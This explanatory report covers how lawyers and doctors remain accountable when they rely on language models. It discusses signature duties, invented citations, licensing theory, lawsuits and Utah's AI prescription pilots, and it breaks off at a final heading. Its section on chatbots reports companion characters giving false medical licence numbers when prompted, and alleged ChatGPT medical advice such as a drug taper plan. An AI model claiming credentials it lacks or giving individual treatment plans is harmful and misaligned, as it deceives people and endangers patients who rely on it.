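# Professional accountability when experts rely on language models

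## What does it mean for a professional to answer for work?

Professional accountability means that a licensed expert, such as a lawyer or a doctor, answers personally for work that goes out under their name. Experts have always handed parts of that work to juniors, trainees and typists, and the law has generally left the responsibility with the person who signs. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, lawyers and doctors have also used language models, programs that write text in reply to a request, for research, drafting and, less often, diagnosis. Regulators in several countries hold that using these models does not change the expert's duties. But those duties are based on the assumption that the person who signs has some view of their own about whether the work is right, and a model makes it easy to sign without forming one.

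### What a signature commits the signer to

An American lawyer who signs and files a brief is also making a certification. Under Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*, which closely tracks the federal rule, the lawyer certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the brief's legal contentions, and that this belief was "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Honestly believing that a case exists is therefore not enough, because a lawyer who never looked it up has certified an inquiry that did not happen. Under the older federal wording, at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc* (1991), the signature also certified that the signer had read the paper.

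A doctor's signature on a clinical note marks "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation", according to *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024). This guidance comes from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people. If a scribe wrote the entry, the doctor's signature authenticates both the document and the care, and the record need not name the scribe. *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements*, from the Medicare claims contractor Noridian, says the signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care. CMS updated its guidance in July 2025, and clinicians must now also sign records transcribed by artificial intelligence, according to LeadingAge's *CMS clarifies Medicare signature requirements*.

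A lawyer vouches for an inquiry into public facts, which anyone with a legal database could repeat, but a doctor vouches for an event in a consulting room, and often the note can be checked only against the doctor's own memory. In her slides *AI and the Clinical Note*, Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision was to stop the drug, but the AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, wrote "Continue tacrolimus." A colleague opening that chart the next day would find nothing odd in the sentence, and once the doctor has signed the note, it stands as the doctor's own account of the plan.

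### Verification, liability and disclosure

The duty of verification is the obligation to check material before signing, filing or acting on it. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, tells them in its August 2026 warning notice *Misuse of AI* to be assured that each authority they cite is genuine, relevant and verifiable, and that it advances the argument. Similarly, Doctors Manitoba's *AI scribes in your practice* tells Canadian physicians to review, edit and finalise every note under their name. It adds that the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends doctors in legal disputes, expects them to correct a model's draft as they would a resident's.

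Liability for harm is the obligation to remedy the damage when the work injures someone. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American medical licensing boards, holds that the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI and should answer for any harm that follows. In *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with such tools but expects the people who created, tested or updated a tool to remain responsible for that work.

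Disclosure means telling the client, patient or court that a model had a part in the work, and it is the least settled of these obligations. The FSMB says physicians should tell patients when and how they use AI, and should get consent before using a tool in a patient's care. The GMC says it is important to discuss new technologies and their limits with patients. The Medical Council of New Zealand, in *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*, asks for informed consent only in some situations. Practice appears to lag behind even the looser versions. The Law Gazette, a trade paper for solicitors, reported a survey by the software company Clio in which 89% of British and Irish legal professionals used AI and 7% of clients recalled hearing about it. The professionals and clients were separate samples, and some of the clients may have had matters that involved no model, or may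 have forgotten being told.

### Four channels of accountability

A breach of these duties can come back to the professional by four routes, and one mistake can set off several of them.

| Channel | Who starts it | What they must show | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court sanction | The judge, or the opposing party by motion | A breach of the court's rules, such as filing without a reasonable inquiry; no injury to the client is necessary | A fine, the other side's legal fees, removal from the case; in grave cases, contempt |
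| Professional discipline | The licensing body, after a complaint, a judge's referral or a self-report | Conduct below the profession's code; no injury is necessary | A reprimand, conditions on practice, suspension, loss of the licence |
| Negligence liability | The injured client or patient | A duty owed, a failure to meet the standard of care, and a loss that the failure caused | Damages, which an insurer often pays |
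| Employer or insurer | The firm, hospital, malpractice insurer or health payer | A breach of a contract, workplace policy or billing rule | Dismissal, refused payment, dearer or narrower cover |

Courts are well placed to catch false citations, because the judge and the opposing lawyer both read the filings. American courts have already penalised many lawyers. Rovini (2026), in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, describes a New York foreclosure appeal, *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, in which the defence cited at least 23 invented cases across five filings. The court treated citing fabricated authority as frivolous in itself. It ordered the lawyer to pay $5,000 for the citations and another $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal, and ordered the client to pay $2,500. Rovini reports that sanctions nationally range from a warning to tens of thousands of dollars. Richmond (2025) lists separate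 federal rules that let a court sanction a lawyer for conduct outside the brief, such as improperly certifying a discovery response or disobeying a pretrial order.

Discipline depends more on somebody choosing to report. The SRA says it has received reports from senior judges and from solicitors who reported themselves, and the Law Gazette counted 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing to the regulator between July 2025 and July 2026. In its 2025 *Ayinde* judgment, the English High Court said that referring the lawyer to the regulator was likely to be appropriate whenever false citations came before it, whether or not AI was involved. Judges don't routinely read clinical notes, but medical boards can already discipline doctors for inadequate records. The FSMB found that inadequate records were the basis for 6% of American boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, before AI scribes were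 common.

Professional discipline and negligence are separate, though people often confuse them. Under the FSMB's policy, carrying out a model's recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care (the skill and caution that the law requires of a competent practitioner) "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A licensing board could act on that alone, but a patient who recovered fully could not sue for negligence, which requires a loss. The defendants can also differ. An employer, a healthcare provider or a developer may also face a negligence claim, according to the October revision of iatroX's *AI and Clinical Negligence* (2026), a guide by a UK clinical-software vendor and so a weak authority. The revision withdrew the guide's original implication that legal liability must rest with the doctor alone.

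This channel is the hardest to observe because employers and insurers act mostly in private. Some of their rules are written down. Medicare may refuse to pay a claim when the record lacks a proper signature, and *Using AI medical scribes*, from the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, discourages automatic signatures on AI-generated text. Many law firms have no written AI rules. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) relays a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am, in which 43% said their firm had no formal AI policy and no plan to write one. Only 9% said their firm had a written policy and enforced it. A firm without a policy can still dismiss a lawyer over a disastrous filing, but it has set no standard that would catch the habit behind the filing earlier.

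### How a model writes, and why it invents

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which word or fragment of a word comes next. To answer a question, the model calculates how probable each possible next piece is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training makes the answers more useful and more often correct, but nothing in this basic loop checks a sentence against a record of what is true. The model can therefore produce a hallucination, which is plausible output that is false or has no source. This can easily happen with legal citations because their form is so regular that two parties, a court and a year look right even if the case never existed.

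The best-known invented case is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which a lawyer cited in a New York federal case in 2023 as a federal appeals court decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that a real but unrelated case, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical*, came from a trial court in 2008. The judge attached the fake opinion to his sanctions ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, then added the fake opinion's full text, with linked citations, and removed it a few days later. A lawyer who checked either database during those days might have found the case there.

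Many professional tools now use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents, such as cases or medical papers, and gives the model relevant passages to draw on and cite. This makes wholly invented sources rarer and gives the reader sources to check. However, the search can still miss the right passage, or the model can misreport it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems built this way. Those rates are evidence that retrieval alone did not eliminate hallucinations, but they are less useful as an estimate for current products, which run on much stronger models.

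The errors that remain with retrieval are also harder to spot. Lexis is preparing labels for the suspect citations that courts discuss, and these distinguish fictional citations from fictional quotations or holdings attributed to real cases. Looking up the reference exposes a fictional citation in seconds, but to catch a false holding, someone has to read and understand the case, which is much of the work the tool was supposed to save. The tacrolimus note belongs with these subtler errors, since the scribe had the consultation to work from and still reversed the decision.

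### Assistance and deference

Accountability depends on whether the professional still judges the model's output, however heavily they use the model. In this report, deference means adopting a model's output without independently judging whether it is right. With assistance, the expert makes that judgement, even if the model wrote most of the text. A lawyer can have a model draft an entire brief, read every case it cites, and be merely assisted. If another lawyer writes every word of a brief but takes one proposition from a chatbot on trust, they have deferred on that proposition.

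Professional bodies take much the same view. The D.C. Bar accepts AI as a starting point for legal work but advises against over-relying on it for tasks that call for professional judgement. The FSMB asks physicians for reasons, which gives a board a way to test their judgement. A physician who follows a model's recommendation should be ready to explain why, and one who departs from it should document the reason. If the algorithm is too complex for anyone to retrace, the physician must still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its result and explain why acting on it meets the standard of care. This last requirement is difficult because a fluent model will supply a rationale along with its recommendation, and a physician can repeat the rationale without having judged either.

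It is difficult for an outsider to tell whether a professional reviewed work before signing it. In *AI in clinical documentation*, an opinion piece by a physician, Castro (2026) imagines a hospital doctor before morning rounds with a polished progress note, most of which he did not write. He reviews it, agrees with most of it and clicks "sign". The chart would look the same if he had signed without reviewing the note.

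Pulse Today, a news site for British GPs, reported a survey in which only 1% of doctors said they would follow an AI system's judgement when they disagreed with it. That is somewhat reassuring, but doctors defer when they have not formed a view of their own, which the survey does not measure. They may do this unintentionally because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking or to miss what it fails to flag. Some newer tools may give doctors no chance to review their output. The Federation of State Medical Boards has set up a workgroup whose remit includes AI that performs parts of medical practice with little or no direct supervision by a physician.

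### How many lawyers and doctors use these tools

AI use is now common in both professions. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that the share of attorneys using AI rose from 30% to 62% in two years. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 53% of users. ChatGPT, a general consumer product, was the most popular tool at 63%, about twice the share of the leading specialist tool. Of the attorneys who avoid AI, 59% gave ethical concerns as a reason.

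Surveys by companies that sell to lawyers show higher adoption. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) drew on more than 700 respondents, and LexisNexis' *Scaling up* put adoption at 94% of 543 UK legal professionals. People who answer a technology vendor's questionnaire probably favour technology, so the Texas figure is the safer guide to the ordinary practitioner. The vendors' surveys are more useful for showing how heavily lawyers use AI. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), the share of law-firm attorneys using AI at least three times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. One in ten respondents to the LexisNexis survey said they now depended on AI to do their job, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals*.

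For American doctors, the main source is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Its headline figure of 81% needs care because it combines use with awareness. It includes the 72% of physicians who had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024, and another 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The survey also covers every kind of AI, including systems that are not language models. Among physicians, 39% used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, three times the 2024 share. About 30% used it to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% for help with diagnosis.

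In late 2025, Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) found that 95% of GPs had received no formal training in the tools. American physicians have had more training, but usually not much. When the AMA asked them which of seven regulatory measures would most increase their trust in AI, they ranked clear rules on who is liable for errors first.

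## Which tasks belong to a licensed profession once a model can do them?

The duties to verify, to pay for harm and to disclose fall on lawyers and doctors partly because the law reserves certain work for them. The reserved work has changed many times. Nurses in many places can now prescribe, for example, which only doctors once could do. Each such change requires deciding who answers for mistakes as well as who does the work. *The System of Professions* (1988), by the sociologist Andrew Abbott, is the best-known account of how these boundaries move. It covers competition between human occupations, but it is also useful for thinking about language models because it separates steps of professional work that a single signature covers.

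### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

Abbott divides professional work into three acts. In diagnosis, the professional gathers the facts of a client's problem and fits them into a category the profession recognises. In inference, they reason from that category to a response when the link between the two isn't obvious. In treatment, they act on the problem. Abbott takes these terms from medicine but applies them to every profession. Suppose a tenant tells a lawyer that the landlord has changed the locks. The lawyer classifies this as an unlawful eviction, works out which precedents help and whether to seek an urgent order or damages, and files a brief.

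Abbott considers inference the most distinctively professional of these acts, and argues that a profession's hold on a task depends on how much inference the task needs. Outsiders can learn a task as a routine if it needs hardly any. But if every case needs so much inference that nobody can connect the profession's methods to its results, outsiders start to doubt that its knowledge makes a difference.

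How much of this work a model takes over depends on the request. A lawyer who asks for a draft arguing that the landlord skipped a required notice has already made the diagnosis and chosen the main argument, although the model will still select authorities and fit them to the facts. A lawyer who pastes in the tenant's emails and asks what claims the tenant has is handing over the diagnosis and most of the inference. A doctor who enters symptoms and test results and asks for likely causes receives a classification, usually with reasons and suggested next steps. Some doctors will compare it with a view they already hold, but in other cases nobody will have formed a view before the model responds. In all these cases, the licensed person still files the brief or orders the drug, and their signature records only that final step.

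### Legal control and control at work

Abbott calls a profession's recognised claim to control a kind of work its jurisdiction. Professions make this claim in law, which can forbid others to do the work; before the public, whose beliefs determine whom people turn to with a problem; and in the workplace, where colleagues settle who does what in practice. Legal and public claims usually change over years or decades, but colleagues can divide their work differently within a week if someone is busy or they get a new tool.

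Rival groups eventually reach settlements over a task. Abbott describes several, and four of them are useful here.

| Settlement | Example among people | Equivalent with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Lawyers alone represent clients in court | Only a licensed person may do the task, and no company may offer the public a model that does it |
| Subordination | A nurse gives the drug that a doctor ordered | A lawyer or doctor directs the model and signs the result |
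| Division of labour | Dentists treat teeth and doctors treat the rest of the body | A company's model handles routine cases and doctors take the complex ones |
| Advisory control | A hospital chaplain comments on a treatment decision that remains the doctor's | Doctors comment on how a company's model handles a task, but cannot stop it |

Regulators treat AI models as subordinates, like a junior or a scribe, but in practice the model may be doing the inference. Abbott saw the same gap between official roles and actual work among people. Subordinates learn much of a profession's knowledge on the job, and in a busy workplace they end up doing work that is officially someone else's. For example, an experienced ward nurse may in effect choose the drug that a new doctor orders.

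That informal arrangement was still fairly accountable, because the nurse had training, a licence to lose and colleagues who knew her record. A model has no licence or income to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the person who signed or on the companies involved. The threat of a penalty makes signers more careful only if some part of the work lets them exercise care. A lawyer who did none of the reasoning in a brief can still answer for a failure to supervise, much as a partner answers for an associate. But a partner has usually watched the associate work and knows which tasks the associate does badly. To supervise a model in the same way, the lawyer would need to know its weaknesses about as well, or redo enough of the reasoning to catch its errors.

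### Whether professions should keep control

The sociologist Eliot Freidson had criticised doctors in his earlier work for protecting their own autonomy, but in *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001) he defended professional control over control by customers or managers. He argued that some work requires discretion, and that neither customers nor managers know enough to judge whether a practitioner has used it well. Practitioners should therefore control training, entry and the evaluation of one another's work. By his reasoning, a patient who relies on a chatbot and a hospital that tells doctors to accept AI drafts to save time create the same problem, because the patient and the hospital's managers may be unable to tell good work from bad.

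Richard and Daniel Susskind reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Future of the Professions* (2015). They described a "grand bargain" in which society gives professions exclusive rights over certain work in return for competent and trustworthy service. They argued that the professions were failing to keep their side of it, because most people could not afford good advice. They expected increasingly capable machines to take over the work task by task, often supervised by people who were not traditional professionals, until the professions had largely disappeared. But they accepted that society might want to reserve some decisions for humans on moral grounds.

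The Susskinds are right that professional control does little for someone who cannot see a professional. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. But the Susskinds' forecast is mostly about who will do the work. Somebody must still pay when the work goes wrong, and licensing is one way the law has identified that person.

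Field studies of experts using AI complicate both accounts. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The AI tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements without explanation, which left the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly used the results in their final judgements, and they put effort into questioning them against their own knowledge. Those in the other two departments left the results out of their decisions. So a hospital can install a tool that plays no real part in its experts' judgements. The study covered only one hospital, and the tools were not language models. A language model would have supplied reasons on request, which might make the questioning easier or make it seem unnecessary.

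Pakarinen and Huising argue in *Relational Expertise* that experts produce much of their expertise in their dealings with clients and colleagues, rather than holding it as a stock of knowledge that a company can move into a machine. This is more convincing for a contested divorce than for a repeat prescription, which is where the first official experiment in removing the clinician has started.

### Chatbots and unlicensed practice

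Licensing laws forbid unqualified people from practising medicine or law. Two groups of American cases now test whether similar arguments work against companies that run chatbots, one involving chatbots that claim to be doctors and the other a chatbot that allegedly did a doctor's work.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, after a state task force had spent months looking for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White, 2026) describes how a reporter for the newsroom Spotlight PA then imitated the state's investigation on five other role-playing and companion sites. Characters on all five gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when the reporter asked for one. Replika's character at first declined to give advice and recommended a healthcare provider, but it supplied a number after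 the reporter told the character that it was a doctor. The test therefore shows what these products will produce when prompted, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users see such claims. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same conditions.

In Abbott's terms, Pennsylvania is protecting doctors' public jurisdiction, because patients use licence numbers to decide whom to trust. A company could fix that problem by stopping its characters from claiming credentials while still letting them discuss symptoms.

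The suits against OpenAI in California go further, because they concern the advice itself. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports an allegation that ChatGPT broke California law when it advised a man on mental health treatment. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* appears to cover the same suit, and reports that it accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

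Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports the clearest example of treatment in Abbott's sense. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. If it did, it produced a plan for one patient, which goes well beyond general information about epilepsy drugs.

No licensed professional took part in any of these exchanges, so a medical board has nobody to discipline. The plaintiffs and the state are trying to hold the company responsible instead, though so far they have only made allegations. An unlicensed-practice claim suits them because it treats the advice as wrongful even if a careful doctor might have given it. That also makes the theory risky for others who offer health information, such as publishers of books and websites. A court that accepted it would have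 to decide when answering a question about a condition becomes treating a person.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah, by contrast, has let a company test AI for routine medication refills. Neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The state's AI office can temporarily suspend rules to test a product if the agency that enforces them agrees. Its director, Zach Boyd, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that medicine's lines about who does what are "kind of sacred", and that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time".

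The first company to benefit was Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the system checks the prescription against a national dispensing record. It then asks about the drug's purpose and effectiveness, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to a pharmacy. Unclear or complex cases go to a doctor. The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Within those limits, it performs all three of Abbott's acts.

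Doctors' involvement shrinks in stages. Under the original plan, a doctor would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor would review every renewal after it reached the pharmacy. From then on, doctors would review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first stage by requiring each group of medicines to reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance.

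In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and it recommended immediate suspension. It called overseeing refills "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners", arguing that each refill requires a fresh clinical decision. Doctronic's proposal had described many refills as routine administrative work that clinicians often complete without clinical contact with the patient.

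The two sides disagree about how much inference a refill needs, but they may be describing different things. The board described what a doctor ought to do, while the state's memorandum describes a common practice in which a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with limited individual review, though it concedes that precise national data are scarce. If that description is accurate, workplaces had already made many renewals routine, and Utah's waiver brought the law closer to existing practice. The practice could still be unsafe, because the same memorandum acknowledges that a patient's full record matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot does.

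The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointed out that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board in a June letter to push for continued physician oversight. For this narrow task, organised medicine had moved from full control to a nearly advisory role. Its advice did have some effect. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the state proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, which has since come off the list.

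The agreement changes who answers for an error. Patients keep every legal remedy, including the right to sue. But the licensing division agrees not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when it stays within the terms. It also agrees not to discipline a clinician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Under that wording, a doctor who reviewed a renewal and missed a dangerous interaction might still face discipline that a doctor who only lent a name would avoid.

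The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* is more reassuring. It tells patients that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order", and that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". The last claim is hard to reconcile with the waiver, which is not among the changes to Doctronic's contract that the office lists. A patient could sue the named physician, but might struggle to show what the physician did wrong if the scheme never required the physician to look at the case.

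In practice, then, the company is the more realistic defendant. Doctronic originally tried to prevent this through its terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, arguing that Doctronic was in effect "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure". This argument fits awkwardly with the case for the pilot, which was that refills were routine enough to automate. Still, the proposal puts liability on the party that controls the system. The office now says participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must insure themselves against it or carry specialist cover.

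Early results favour the system. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the system's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally carried mild risk. These data came from a period of close review, and the state had only begun to arrange outside validation.

Utah has since extended the approach. A second renewal pilot, with a company called Legion, covers only maintenance drugs for psychiatric conditions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October 2026 the state approved its first pilot for initial prescriptions, in which Nolla Health's system treats mild acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). At first, two physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to have prescriptions reviewed after they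 are issued instead, once its system has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and missed none of its mandatory stopping rules across hundreds of cases. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review.

All of these are temporary waivers, but Utah's slides also list possible permanent arrangements. One is modelled on a physician's licence, with federally evaluated training, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. Regulators could then suspend a system's licence if it performed badly, but they might hesitate to do so over a single serious error, because suspension would interrupt care for everyone who relied on the system rather than for one doctor's patients.

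## Can an expert take a model's answer as they would a colleague's word?

Outside experiments such as Utah's, a licensed person still signs the work and has to decide how much of it to take on trust. Lawyers and doctors already learn most of what they know from other people. A doctor who prescribes a statin, for example, did not run the drug trials. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for coming to know something because someone else said it. If professionals may rely on colleagues' testimony, it is not obvious why they should treat a model differently, especially if it makes fewer mistakes. Whether they should depends on why anyone's word is a good reason to believe something, and philosophers disagree about that.

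### Relying on work that nobody could do alone

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that relying on experts is rational and often unavoidable. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none. B can still rationally believe the claim if B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons for believing it, even if B could not understand A's evidence. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

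Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number. Scientists rarely repeat a colleague's experiment unless it is important and something about it seems wrong. So it is not unusual for a professional to use a result they could not reproduce, and they are not at fault merely for relying on it.

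But Hardwig adds the condition that a chain of people relying on each other must end with someone who has the evidence, because an appeal to authority cannot establish a fact by itself. When a lawyer cites a case that a model invented, the judge relies on the lawyer and the lawyer relies on the model, but nobody has read the opinion because it does not exist.

Hardwig's argument also has limits when a professional relies on others. His layperson cannot check what the expert says, whereas a lawyer can look up a case in a minute. He also asks only when a belief is rational, and a lawyer with good grounds for trusting a model's citation could still breach the filing rules by not checking it.

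### Accounts of why testimony works

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs independent evidence that a speaker is reliable, as they would for a thermometer. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has personally checked enough of what others say to have that evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggested that the problem may be less severe. Young children mostly hear people talk about things that child and speaker can both see, such as a cat or a toy under the piano, so they gather early evidence that speakers usually know what they are talking about.

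On this account, a professional can in principle rely on a model. A lawyer who has checked 200 of a tool's citations and found 198 of them sound has real evidence about the next one. But that evidence covers only that kind of task, and it may no longer apply after the model is updated. The childhood evidence that Goldman describes does not support relying on a model, because it came from people. A person who gives a case name, a court and a page number has usually seen the case, but a model can produce all three without drawing on it.

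Anti-reductionists, including Coady, think that people may accept what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, point out that users who accept a model's answer without citations are probably relying on this default. (Citations are not a complete remedy, since they can raise trust in wrong answers too.)

Goldman gives an example of how the default can fail. You are resting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You can reasonably believe them until you open your eyes and see that they are wearing a blindfold. A lawyer who knows that models invent cases is in a similar position when a model supplies a citation from its training alone. There is less reason to doubt a model's answer to a question that thousands of textbooks answer the same way, and there will be less still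 as models improve. If the blindfolded speaker turned out to be right 99 times in 100, you could reasonably start believing them again, but you would then be relying on their track record, as reductionists recommend.

Jennifer Lackey takes a position between these two. She holds that the hearer needs some positive reason to trust the speaker and that the statement itself must be reliable. In her best-known example, a teacher who privately rejects evolution teaches it accurately, and her pupils gain knowledge that she lacks because she does not believe what she teaches. This seems to help the case for models, since it means a source can pass on knowledge without believing it.

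The assurance view is the least favourable to models. Richard Moran, in "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005), argued that telling someone something differs from giving them evidence, such as a footprint, because the speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what they say. This gives the hearer a reason to believe it, and grounds for complaint if it is false. A model can produce the sentence "I have verified this citation", but nobody has taken responsibility for its truth. The company that runs the model could do so by accepting liability for the model's answers. In its original terms in Utah, Doctronic tried to disclaim that liability.

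Moran's account fits professional life because a signature is an assurance to a court or a patient. A lawyer who passes on a model's claim unchecked gives the judge an assurance that nobody gave the lawyer. But willingness to take the blame does not make a statement true, and a sincere junior colleague who would be ashamed of a mistake may still make more mistakes than a model. Responsibility improves accuracy only if it makes people more careful or lets others find and correct their errors.

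### Can a model testify at all?

Most philosophers of testimony have held that only people can testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this view to three assumptions. A testifier must intend to convey something, be open to judgement as a rational and responsible agent, and be someone others can trust. Lackey, despite her example of the teacher, excludes devices because they lack a person's intentions, desires and motives. Sanford Goldberg stresses responsibility. If a computer gives false information, he argues, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, never the computer. The third assumption draws on Annette Baier's point that trust can be betrayed. If a bridge collapses, its engineers may have betrayed people's trust, but the bridge has not.

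Some older objections to saying that machines make assertions no longer apply. In 2021 Freiman and Boaz Miller pointed out that machines could not understand puns or skilfully answer a question out of context, but current models do both. The objections about responsibility are unaffected, because a more capable model still has nothing to lose if its answer is wrong.

Even if models cannot testify, people can still learn from them. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony" because no one is speaking, but she accepts that a passenger who hears one has a sound basis for believing it. Deciding whether a model's answers count as testimony therefore does not settle whether a professional may believe them. It matters more for whether anyone besides the professional can be held to account when an answer is wrong.

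Freiman proposes a separate category called "AI-testimony". An output counts if it states a claim or lets the user infer one, an AI generated it with no other person directly involved, and the user experiences it much as they would a human's statement. If the claim is also true, Freiman says the user has gained knowledge by AI-testimony. The category excludes a defibrillator playing a recorded instruction and a phone reading out a text from one's brother, which is still the brother's testimony. The model doesn't need intentions, and questions of trust and blame concern the people and institutions behind it. Freiman leaves open how to divide the blame among them.

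Freiman's definition describes fairly well how people use chatbots. Petruzella (2026) observes that people already challenge models' outputs, accept corrections from them and cite them as sources. But the definition is a poor guide to when a professional should believe a chatbot, because none of its conditions concerns reliability. A lawyer who happened to get one real case from a chatbot that usually invented cases would meet every condition. The definition also requires the output to feel like a human's statement, which is awkward because that resemblance is part of what tempts people to trust a model as they would a colleague. A Virginia Tech thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, calls the wider effort to adapt such concepts to AI the "Revisionary Stance". It notes that present systems probably lack the communicative intentions that testimony usually requires.

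Another option is to treat the answer as an instrument reading. Doctors can rely on a blood analyser without considering its sincerity because technicians calibrate it against known samples. The philosopher Ernest Sosa argued that people earn the right to trust an instrument by using it repeatedly and finding its readings true. This is a healthy attitude for a professional, but a fuel gauge measures one quantity through one physical link. A model produces sentences about almost anything, so there is no single quantity to calibrate. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) finds problems with treating answers either as testimony or as instrument readings, and proposes a new classification of the beliefs people acquire from chatbots.

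Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a model inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of a testifier. Its training text contains reports by people who looked, measured and corrected each other, so its answers partly reflect their care. But once training ends, a new fact can change those answers only if something supplies it, such as a search, a measurement or a human reviewer. Reynolds distinguishes this live correction from the correction inherited through training. A calibrated test gives much stronger support for a claim about the amount of lead in a blood sample than a model that produced the number because such numbers are typical, even when both results are stated in the same sentence.

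The account also helps explain why models invent citations. Training preserves general patterns better than exact records, so a model may describe an area of law well while making up the quotations, case numbers and author lists that readers use to check a claim. Retrieval supplies those records, but it should help much less with a question about a particular patient that depends on a new measurement. This prediction is plausible, but Reynolds has only proposed the clinical experiment that would test it.

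### What could count as evidence of reliability

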